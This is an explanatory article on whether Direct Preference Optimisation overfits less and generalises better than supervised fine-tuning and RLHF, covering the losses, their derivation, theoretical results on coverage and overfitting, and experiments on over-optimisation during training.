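# Does preference tuning with DPO overfit less and generalise better than supervised fine-tuning and RLHF? The evidence so far

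## The three training methods and the claim about them

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model can continue almost any passage but makes a poor assistant, because it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions. So developers train it again, on much smaller datasets that show how it should answer. This phase is called post-training.

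Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) train it on preferences, which are records of which of two answers a person or another model rated higher. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the newest of the three methods. DPO has a reputation for training more stably than RLHF, and for overfitting less and generalising better than SFT. Either claim could easily be true without the other.

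### One prompt, two answers

For example, a labeller might compare two answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky. Answer B says that the sky reflects the sea. The labeller prefers A. In the usual notation, the prompt is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected answer is $y_l$ (for "lose").

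A language model gives every possible answer a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, called the "policy" in reinforcement learning, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. The formulas use logarithms because whole answers have very small probabilities. A short answer might have a log-probability of −40.

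**SFT** uses answer A and throws B away. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the example:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t})$$

SFT lowers this loss by raising the probability of each token of A at its position, including the tokens of any clumsy phrase in A. Nothing in the loss marks B as a mistake.

**RLHF** uses both answers, in two stages. The developers begin by fitting a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, built theirs in the common way, by adding a one-number output to a pretrained language model. The link between these numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 account of paired comparisons:

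$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A and B get equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change them. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response labelled as preferred, over all the labelled pairs.

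Then the language model writes fresh answers to the prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards the answers that score well. For a single prompt, the objective to be maximised is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_\phi$ is the fitted reward model and the sum, which runs over all possible answers, is the average reward. Training averages this objective over the prompts. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model, and beta ($\beta$) sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it learned from. It also keeps the language model from collapsing onto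 a handful of high-scoring answers. On the sky prompt, the language model might come up with an answer C, about sunsets, that no labeller has ever seen. RLHF will train on C all the same, and will trust the reward model's opinion of it.

The usual algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). It limits the size of each update and trains an additional network, the value network, to estimate how much reward to expect. An answer counts as good only if its reward exceeds that estimate. PPO keeps four networks in memory at once, compared with two for DPO, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). GRPO, a later algorithm, has no value network and instead samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preferences with a program that checks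 each answer, such as the result of a sum.

**DPO** also uses both A and B, but it needs no reward model and no fresh answers. It scores an answer by its implicit reward, which is beta times the log of the answer's probability relative to the reference model:

$$\hat r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The loss, averaged over the recorded pairs, is then

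$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\big)$$

It falls as A's implicit reward pulls ahead of B's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference model gives A a log-probability of −40 and B one of −38, so that it slightly favours the wrong answer, and that beta is 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then moves A to −38 and B to −46, A's implicit reward becomes 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and B's becomes 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8. The margin is then 1, and the loss falls to 0.31.

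But suppose training had moved A to −43 and B to −51. The margin is again 1 and the loss 0.31, although the correct answer is now less likely than before training. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert warns that the preferred answers' log-probability can drift down while the margin widens, and illustrates this with a training run of a small Olmo model. SFT can lower its loss on A only by making A more likely.

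The gradient of the DPO loss shows where the training effort goes:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The square bracket pushes A up and B down. The factor in front of it is large when the implicit reward has the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the margin grows; in the example it falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Rafailov and colleagues found that a cruder version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The factor never quite reaches zero, though, and theorists later argued that the loss therefore has no finite optimum when every label on a pair points the same way.

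### Where the DPO loss comes from

The loss looks like something a person might simply have made up. In fact it follows from the RLHF objective in a few lines.

Fix a prompt, leave $x$ out of the notation, and write the KL divergence out as an average of log-ratios. Changing the sign and dividing by beta turns the maximisation into

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

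The denominator is the reference model's probability, scaled up for answers with a high reward. It would be a probability distribution itself if it summed to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$, makes it one. The expression then becomes a KL divergence between $\pi$ and the rescaled distribution, minus $\log Z$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is

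$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is no use directly, because nobody can sum over every possible answer to get $Z$. But the equation also runs backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi^*(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$$

Substituting this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry model cancels the term $\beta \log Z$, because the model depends only on the difference between two rewards and the term is the same for both answers. This leaves the probability of the human label in terms of the policy alone. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the trainable $\pi_\theta$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss. This is why the paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

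The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF share an optimum under ideal conditions, but not that they produce the same model from a finite set of preference pairs. The DPO loss depends only on the answers in the dataset, and many models can have the same margins on those answers but behave differently on others. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, shows formally that DPO drops a constraint, so its solutions include RLHF's and others, and the model may generalise poorly when the pairs cover too narrow a range. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which DPO learns from human labels on answers collected beforehand, while RLHF learns from the model's current answers, using the reward model's estimates as labels.

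Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, go further and argue that the equivalence itself fails when the reference model is bad enough. At the optimum, A's lead over B in log-probability equals its lead in the reference model plus the reward difference divided by beta. With a reward difference of 1 and a beta of 0.1, training adds 10 to A's lead, which is enough to overturn the lead of 2 that B had in the example. Had B started 12 ahead, it would still finish 2 ahead, even though the DPO loss would have fallen throughout training. They are right that DPO improves answers relative to the reference model and doesn't guarantee that A ends up ahead of B. But this is a weaker argument that DPO and RLHF differ, because RLHF's optimum also leaves B ahead here, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and $Z$ cancels for any reference model.

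### DPO usually comes after SFT

DPO is normally a second stage of training, because its reference model is an SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues started from an existing SFT model where there was one, and otherwise made one by fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Researchers still start from SFT models. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, for example, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, DPO and two DPO-style methods, KTO and ORPO, starting all four from the same SFT checkpoint.

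"DPO beats SFT" usually means that SFT plus DPO beats SFT alone. The DPO model has had more training and more data, including information about which answers are worse, and some of its advantage may come from that rather than from the loss. A fairer comparison is with a model that gets a second round of SFT on the preferred answers. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this on summaries of Reddit posts, the extra round brought no significant improvement over the original SFT model, which suggests that learning from the worse answers contributed to DPO's advantage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, also trained models with DPO but no prior SFT, which helps separate DPO's effect from that of SFT.

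### Four things people mean by generalising

In the standard sense, a model overfits when it does well on its training data but worse on new data from the same source. The natural test for DPO is to hold back some labelled pairs and measure how often the implicit reward scores the preferred answer higher. For SFT, it is to measure the loss on held-back example answers.

However, ranking two given answers is a different skill from writing a good one. He and colleagues tracked both in a DPO run on HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. As the model moved away from its reference model, its accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising. Its win rate against the reference model, meaning the share of comparisons in which its answer was judged better, peaked and then fell. The model never overfitted by the textbook test, but its answers got worse, which is known as over-optimisation.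 Checking only the held-out pairs would have missed this. The result comes from one dataset, but it shows that held-out accuracy and win rate can move in opposite directions.

**Score on new domains.** The test inputs may come from a different source than the training data. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, then had them summarise news articles, with GPT-4 comparing each summary to a human-written one. The share of these comparisons a model wins, its out-of-domain win rate, matters most to somebody choosing a model to use.

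**Generalisation gap.** This is the in-domain score minus the out-of-domain score. Kirk and colleagues treat a smaller gap as better generalisation, because less of the performance disappears on the way to the new domain. The trouble is that the gap and the out-of-domain score can rank two models in opposite orders. In this invented case model P is better everywhere and still has four times the gap:

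| | In-domain win rate | Out-of-domain win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Model Q | 52% | 47% | 5 points |

Real models can also have a smaller gap yet perform worse on the new domain. Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to write summaries, with Reddit as the old domain and news as the new one. SFT on a mixture of both domains gave a win rate of 57.3% on news and a gap of 4.3 points. SFT on news summaries written by a larger model gave a win rate of 83.4% on news and a gap of 12.3 points.

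The gap also depends on the test sets. Before any post-training, the same Llama model won 45% of comparisons on Reddit and 16% on news, a gap of 29 points. From engineering questions to cooking questions, its win rate rose by 7 points, a gap of minus 7. Gaps are therefore useful for judging training methods only when the methods are compared on the same two test sets. Even then, a model that scores low on the first set will look robust because its score has little room to fall.

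**Retention of earlier abilities.** Training a model to converse politely may make it worse at arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues use the established term "alignment tax" for cases where preference training improves the intended behaviour but makes the model worse than the SFT model at other things. A method can do well on this measure by changing the model very little.

### What the DPO paper claimed

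The abstract of the 2023 paper that introduced DPO describes RLHF as "complex and often unstable" and DPO as "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight". To explain the difference in stability, Rafailov and colleagues argue that the RLHF objective contains a normalising term that doesn't change the optimum, but without which the training signal can be very noisy. PPO can supply this term through the value network, which may itself be hard to train, while DPO doesn't need the term. This argument is about how smoothly training runs and has no direct bearing on how the finished model handles unfamiliar prompts.

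They also reported good results with "virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", on models of up to 6 billion parameters. But Lambert recalls that after the paper came out in May 2023, it took until about the autumn for anyone to find the right data and settings. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, still credit DPO with improving training stability, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it as simpler to implement and more stable to train than RLHF.

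The original DPO paper made much more cautious claims about generalisation. It listed as an open question how DPO generalises out of distribution compared with learning from an explicit reward model, and offered a small test on news articles as initial evidence that DPO could do about as well as PPO. It also raised the possibility that a slight late decline in one of its dialogue experiments may have been a sign of over-optimisation. Later assessments have sometimes been less favourable. Xiao and colleagues, for example, rate classic RLHF "strong" out of distribution and DPO "weak", while agreeing that DPO takes less compute and is more stable to train.

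*THaLLE* (2024), a technical report on language models for mock exams in financial analysis, explicitly claims that DPO overfits less than SFT, which the 2023 paper did not. It reports that DPO models overfit more slowly than SFT models and hypothesises that the reference model acted as a regulariser, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The main evidence came from fine-tuning one model, Llama3-8B. SFT made it worse than it had been at the start, while DPO kept improving it. The report acknowledges that the SFT runs went wrong when the configuration was not properly adjusted, so bad settings may explain part of the measured difference.

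## What theory predicts about overfitting

Theorists have compared DPO mainly with RLHF and have written much less about SFT. Most of their results describe the model each method would produce if training continued until its objective could improve no further. Real training stops earlier, so the results are better at predicting the direction in which a model will change than its final state.

### When all the labels agree

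Let $m$ be the amount that training has added to the preferred answer's lead in log-probability:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The DPO loss on the pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, which keeps falling as $m$ grows and has no minimum at any finite $m$. In the example about the sky, $m$ was 10. The loss would have been lower at 20 and lower still at 200.

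*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the penalty for straying from the reference model ineffective. If every labeller prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite difference in reward. The best policy then never produces B, however strong the penalty, which is set by beta. With a larger beta, a smaller $m$ gives the same loss, but the loss still keeps falling as $m$ grows.

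When labellers disagree, the loss is lowest at a finite value of $m$. For example, if beta is 0.1 and 20% of labellers prefer B, raising $m$ lowers the loss on the labels for A but raises it on the labels for B. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts an 80% preference for A, which happens at an $m$ of about 14. If the labels are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as $m$ grows, and $m$ has to reach about 46 before the loss is down to 0.01.

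Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed an alternative, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which uses the squared loss $\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. With a beta of 0.1, the target for $m$ is 5, and the loss increases equally as $m$ moves above or below it.

| Loss | Labels | Best value of $m$ | Change in the odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | All for A | No limit (46 for a loss of 0.01) | No limit (10²⁰-fold at 46) |
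| DPO | 80% for A | 14 | About a million-fold |
| IPO | All for A | 5 | About 150-fold |
| IPO | 80% for A | 3 | About 20-fold |

The second row shows that a beta of 0.1 is a weak penalty even when everything works as intended, because the odds still change a million-fold.

Labels in real datasets are unanimous far more often than people's preferences are. If labellers prefer A 80% of the time, three of them will all choose A about half the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. DPO will then train the model as if a mild preference were absolute. This is ordinary overfitting, because the model fits sampling noise.

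RLHF has the same problem in principle, since a perfectly fitted reward model would also need infinite rewards. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then underfits the labels. If the reward model learns a difference of only 2, for instance, the best $m$ is 20, and the KL penalty keeps the language model at that value. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise in this way. However, stopping training early also keeps $m$ finite, so the argument predicts overfitting mainly in long training runs on small datasets.

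Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues first posted their paper in October 2023, five months after the DPO paper, and tested the argument only on toy problems. In one of these, a policy chose among three answers, and the data contained one comparison of each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put almost all the probability on the top answer at every beta they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when beta was large. At the smaller betas normally used, IPO moves further from the reference policy. If two answers start out equally likely and every label prefers the same one, IPO's optimal policy gives that answer a probability of 62% at a beta of 1 and 99.3% at a beta of 0.1.

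This doesn't imply that DPO overfits more than SFT. The SFT loss on an example reaches zero only when the model gives that exact answer a probability of 1, and it includes no reference model. Both losses therefore favour fitting the training data without limit. In the limit, SFT determines the probability of every answer to a training prompt, while DPO only makes answer B negligibly probable relative to answer A and leaves the probabilities of other answers undetermined.

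### Where the probability goes

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF with PPO can reach also minimises the DPO loss, and that some policies PPO cannot reach minimise it too.

The first half follows from the derivation of DPO. If a policy is optimal for a reward model, its implicit reward equals the model's score up to a constant, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss. When the reward model fits the labels as well as possible, that loss is already as low as it can be. An example is enough to show the second half. Suppose there are three possible answers and the data consist of one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

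| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy from PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ a probability of $a$ and $y_2$ a probability of $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\left(1 + (b/a)^\beta\right)$. The loss is at its minimum of zero whenever $b$ is zero, even if $a$ is only 0.1. The other 0.9 can go to $y_3$, a response that appears nowhere in the data and to which the reference model gives zero probability. This can't happen with RLHF, because its optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so the probability of $y_3$ stays at zero.

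The example needs two conditions that language models don't meet. Training would have to reach the exact minimum, with the probability of $y_2$ at zero, and the reference model would have to give $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero, whereas a language model gives every string of tokens a nonzero probability. The second condition matters more. Suppose that the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of one in a million and beta is 0.1. RLHF will then produce the same lopsided policy if its reward model scores $y_3$ about 1.5 higher than $y_1$, and no label in the data contradicts that score. More generally, once every answer has some reference probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also optimal for some reward function that fits the labels equally well. The difference between the methods then depends on how likely a reward model is to make such a mistake, which the theorem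 doesn't cover.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models overrate unfamiliar answers, and they blame narrow data for the failures of both methods. They argue for PPO because it generates such answers during training and applies the KL penalty to them. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, both DPO and the reward model overrated some answers that the data didn't cover. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept the probability of such answers low.

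Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, objected that examples of this kind assume unanimous labels and put no limit on the error in the learned reward. They assumed instead that DPO's implicit reward is nearly correct, on average, for the answers that the reference model writes, but DPO can still fail under this easier condition. If the policy gives each of those answers slightly less probability than it should, the remaining probability goes to other answers. If 1% goes to an answer with a reference probability of zero, the KL divergence becomes infinite and the RLHF objective falls to minus infinity. This counterexample also relies on a reference probability of zero, but it doesn't need an infinite margin.

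Song and colleagues proved a general result about coverage, which is how well the reference model's answers represent those that another policy might give. DPO needs global coverage, in which some constant $C$ limits the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for every policy and every answer. Under that condition, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most the order of $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward. They proved a similar bound for RLHF, but its constant has to hold only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. RLHF stays within that distance if its rewards are bounded, as they are when developers clip them. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a beta of 0.1, the divergence can't exceed 20.

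RLHF therefore has the stronger guarantee, but neither guarantee gives a useful numerical bound. If any policy is allowed, $C$ is at least as large as the number of possible answers. Song and colleagues capped their summaries at 53 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10²⁴⁹ strings of that length. They also note that RLHF's constant can grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. In their experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter summariser, they added a KL penalty to DPO, measured on answers newly sampled from the model. This reduced the final divergence from the reference model from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%.

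### When unseen answers gain

DPO can shift probability to unseen answers that are better than those in the data. Song and colleagues describe a model in which three answers lie on a line, so that making one end more likely makes the other less likely. Suppose the answers get better from left to right and start at 33% each, and the data only compare the left answer with the middle one. Labellers prefer the middle answer, and DPO fits this preference by making answers further to the right more likely. If each step to the right adds one unit of log-probability, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both the preferred and rejected answers have become less likely, because probability has moved to the best answer, which no labeller saw. A falling probability for preferred answers, like the one Lambert warned about, can therefore accompany good generalisation as well as bad.

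Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, used an equivalent model to show the opposite outcome. They doubted that DPO would reach the policy in Song and colleagues' counterexample, so they looked for a failure at the exact minimum of the loss. Suppose the three answers now have rewards of 1, 0 and 2 from left to right, and nearly all the comparisons are between the left answer and the middle one. The left answer wins 73% of these, so DPO shifts probability towards the left. With a beta of 1, the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The best answer is the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 1 to about 0.85.

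More data or better coverage would not help, because the example already has unlimited, correctly generated labels and the reference model gives each answer a third of the probability. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have tilted to the right, but DPO would have too if the data had contained equal numbers of each comparison. The failure therefore requires both an inflexible model and an unbalanced dataset. The example doesn't contradict Song and colleagues' proof that global coverage is enough, because they assume that the implicit reward is nearly correct, which is impossible with this model.

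Of the reward functions its model can express, DPO chooses the one that best predicts the labels, weighting each pair by its frequency in the data. A language model has billions of parameters, but there are far more possible answers than that, so it can't set the probability of each answer independently.

Gopalan and colleagues also proposed a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable offset to the reward of each training answer so that the loss can fit labels that are hard to fit otherwise, without distorting the policy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. The original model scored 25.4%, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. In history, DPO lowered the score from 38.1% to 32.6%. The comparison included no RLHF model, so it did not test the claim that RLHF avoids the problem.

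### When the models cannot fit the preferences

DPO could outperform RLHF when RLHF's separate reward model is too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods when the policy, the reward model, both or neither are too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
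|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the best policy** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

When the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimises for a distorted goal, while DPO can still fit the labels directly. This can easily happen. In a 2022 case that Shi and colleagues mention, developers trained a 175-billion-parameter language model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. When the policy is too limited instead, RLHF still learns the right goal and finds the best policy available, whereas DPO may find a worse one, as in the example with three answers on a line. In the bottom right-hand cell, the two methods tie if both networks can express exactly the same rewards.

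I would be hard to say in general which cell a real project falls into, since nobody knows the true reward.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that no reward function can fit under the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that people choose A over B 73% of the time, and B over C 73% of the time. Under the model, each figure corresponds to a reward difference of 1, so A's reward must exceed C's by 2, and people should choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no set of scores can reproduce all three figures, even though the majority choices give a consistent order. Wills and colleagues measure this inconsistency across all triples of answers and prove that it can cause an error that a larger model cannot remove. The reward models used in RLHF rely on the same differences between scores, so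 this problem gives neither DPO nor RLHF an advantage.

### Why reinforcement learning may still win

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum under three conditions: the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards, the optimisation is exact, and the model can represent the best policy. The result holds for any number of preference pairs, however narrow their coverage. The intuition is that the reward model learns from the same labels as DPO, and sampling new answers from the language model adds no human judgements, so using a reward model can lose information but can't create any.

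Yet training a separate reward model helped when they tried it. They trained small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that the choice of algorithm couldn't explain the result. They trained one version on the human-labelled pairs. For the other, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the current model and trained it on the two that a reward model ranked best and worst. The second version did better, although its reward model had started from the same checkpoint and been trained on the same human labels.

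One theory is that RLHF overfits less than DPO because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A function that recognises a good summary may be much simpler than one that writes it, and a network can learn a simple function from fewer examples. RLHF first finds a simple reward that explains the labels, then considers only policies that are optimal for such a reward, and this narrower search would reduce overfitting. DPO searches all the policies its model can express, including those that fit the labels without following any simple standard of quality.

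This is consistent with the idea that a language model is "secretly a reward model". A reward model and a policy are interchangeable in theory, but converting a reward into a policy takes reinforcement learning. An explicit reward model only has to score the finished summary, while a policy must also reflect, at every word, which continuations are likely to turn out well. DPO has to learn all of that from the labels.

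The hypothesis predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning. Training on the reward model's rankings improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. Next, they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. A reward model would need the information in the human summary to score this perfectly, and a model with that information could write the summary itself. The advantage disappeared again. Another pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly, so the models hadn't already reached the maximum.

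They also found that a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out the language model's best summaries about as well as one of the same size, which suggests that checking is the simpler task here. The evidence is fairly persuasive for summarisation, though two-word summaries leave less room for any method to outperform the others. The hypothesis also implies that the gap should close with enough data, but it stayed at 10 to 12 points for every dataset size they tried. They think this is because the full dataset is still far too small.

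Swamy and colleagues proved a theorem that bears on SFT. It concerns SPIN, which treats each SFT example as the preferred answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. A linear version of SPIN has, on average, exactly the same gradient as SFT, so contrasting good answers with the model's own attempts adds nothing in this version. Any advantage over SFT would have to come from elsewhere, such as human judgements about which answers are worse.

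### What generalisation bounds can settle

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's performance on new data can fall short, given the number of training examples, $n$. Li, Yi and colleagues (January 2026) proved a bound for RLHF in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. It is of order $n^{-1/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as much data halves it. Training by stochastic gradient steps adds a term of order $T^{-1/8}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

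The assumptions are strong. The true reward must be a linear function of fixed features of the prompt and answer, and the prompts must cover more and more of those features as the dataset grows. Here $n$ is the number of prompts, not preference pairs. The training algorithm also has access to the true reward of every answer, so Li and colleagues leave out the learned reward model, whose mistakes are the usual explanation for over-optimisation in RLHF.

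For DPO, Wills and colleagues derived bounds that separate the error due to limited data from the errors due to a limited network and inconsistent preferences. The bounds apply to the DPO loss, and through it to how accurately the implicit reward ranks pairs of answers. Even a loss only 0.01 above the minimum allows this accuracy to be 14 percentage points below the best possible. They also warn that accurate ranking doesn't establish that the model writes better answers, which fits the run in which He and colleagues saw accuracy rise while the win rate fell.

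These results can't rank the two methods. One bounds how much expected reward is lost, net of the KL penalty, and the other bounds errors in predicting labels. They also count different kinds of example and make different assumptions. Even if they matched in all these respects, the method with the looser bound might still do better every time, because an upper bound only rules out results worse than a certain level.

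To rank two methods, a proof must show that one method's error stays above some level on a problem and that the other's falls below that level on the same problem. Shi and colleagues prove this for a task they constructed, in which an answer has $d$ features but only $k$ of them affect its reward. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model can bring its error down to about $k \log d / n$. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, the reward model's error is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. But it gets this low only if the fitting method searches for a reward that depends on few features, which the standard Bradley–Terry loss does not do.

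## Overfitting and stability during training

Proofs can't rank the methods, but developers can monitor a model during training by saving copies at intervals, called checkpoints, and testing each one. With DPO, their conclusions depend heavily on which test they use.

### Training for several epochs

*THaLLE* reported slower overfitting with DPO than with SFT in models trained on about 9,400 mock questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst exam. The SFT runs usually converged within one to three epochs (passes through the data), but the paper has no curves comparing the two methods over time.

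The team's final scores suggest that DPO may have overfit slowly because it learned slowly. SFT beat DPO on all three test exams with both fine-tuned models. For Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, SFT raised the score on the 2020 exam from 57.4% to 66.8%, while DPO raised it only to 58.9%. To test this explanation, the team would have needed to compare the methods at points where both had improved by the same amount.

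Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, found that further DPO training improved a model's benchmark score even after the model appeared to overfit. They gave Mistral-7B, an open model, one epoch of SFT on about 200,000 dialogues, followed by DPO on pairs of answers to 64,000 prompts. GPT-4's ratings determined which answer in each pair counted as preferred. After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked the training pairs perfectly, which they took as a sign of strong overfitting. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, still rose from 7.00 after one epoch to 7.34 after three. Longer DPO training hurt performance only when SFT had lasted more than one epoch.

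They also ran a control, a second round of SFT on the top-rated answers from the same preference data. This lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 6.19, whereas one epoch of DPO raised it to 7.00. This is better evidence for DPO over SFT than the exam results, because both methods used the same prompts and the same preferred answers. The comparison still has weaknesses, because GPT-4 both rated the training answers and marked the test. The peak learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 40 times lower for DPO than for SFT, so an epoch of DPO is not equivalent to an epoch of SFT.

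### Quality can fall within the first epoch

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a similar loss called SLiC, each at seven values of beta. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the ones in the dataset. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rate rose and then fell. When beta was small, most runs did best after a quarter of the first epoch and then got worse.

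At that point the model had not yet completed one pass through the dataset, so repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain the decline. It looks like over-optimisation instead.

They fitted the win rates with a formula. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve climbs while $d$ is small, peaks where $\log d = a/b - 1$, and then descends.

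The formula comes from research on RLHF. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, trained a second reward model on its labels, and measured how the gold score changed as they optimised against the second model. Over-optimisation was therefore a known problem in RLHF before it was found in DPO, which has no separate reward model. The shared formula is only weak evidence of a shared cause, though, since a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted the DPO-style runs about as well. The 2024 experiments also included no PPO runs, so they can't show which method starts to decline sooner.

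Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted furthest and began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was more stable and showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. This may partly explain why the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr kept improving for three epochs, although its data and starting model were also different. Rafailov and colleagues didn't have the computing power to test larger models.

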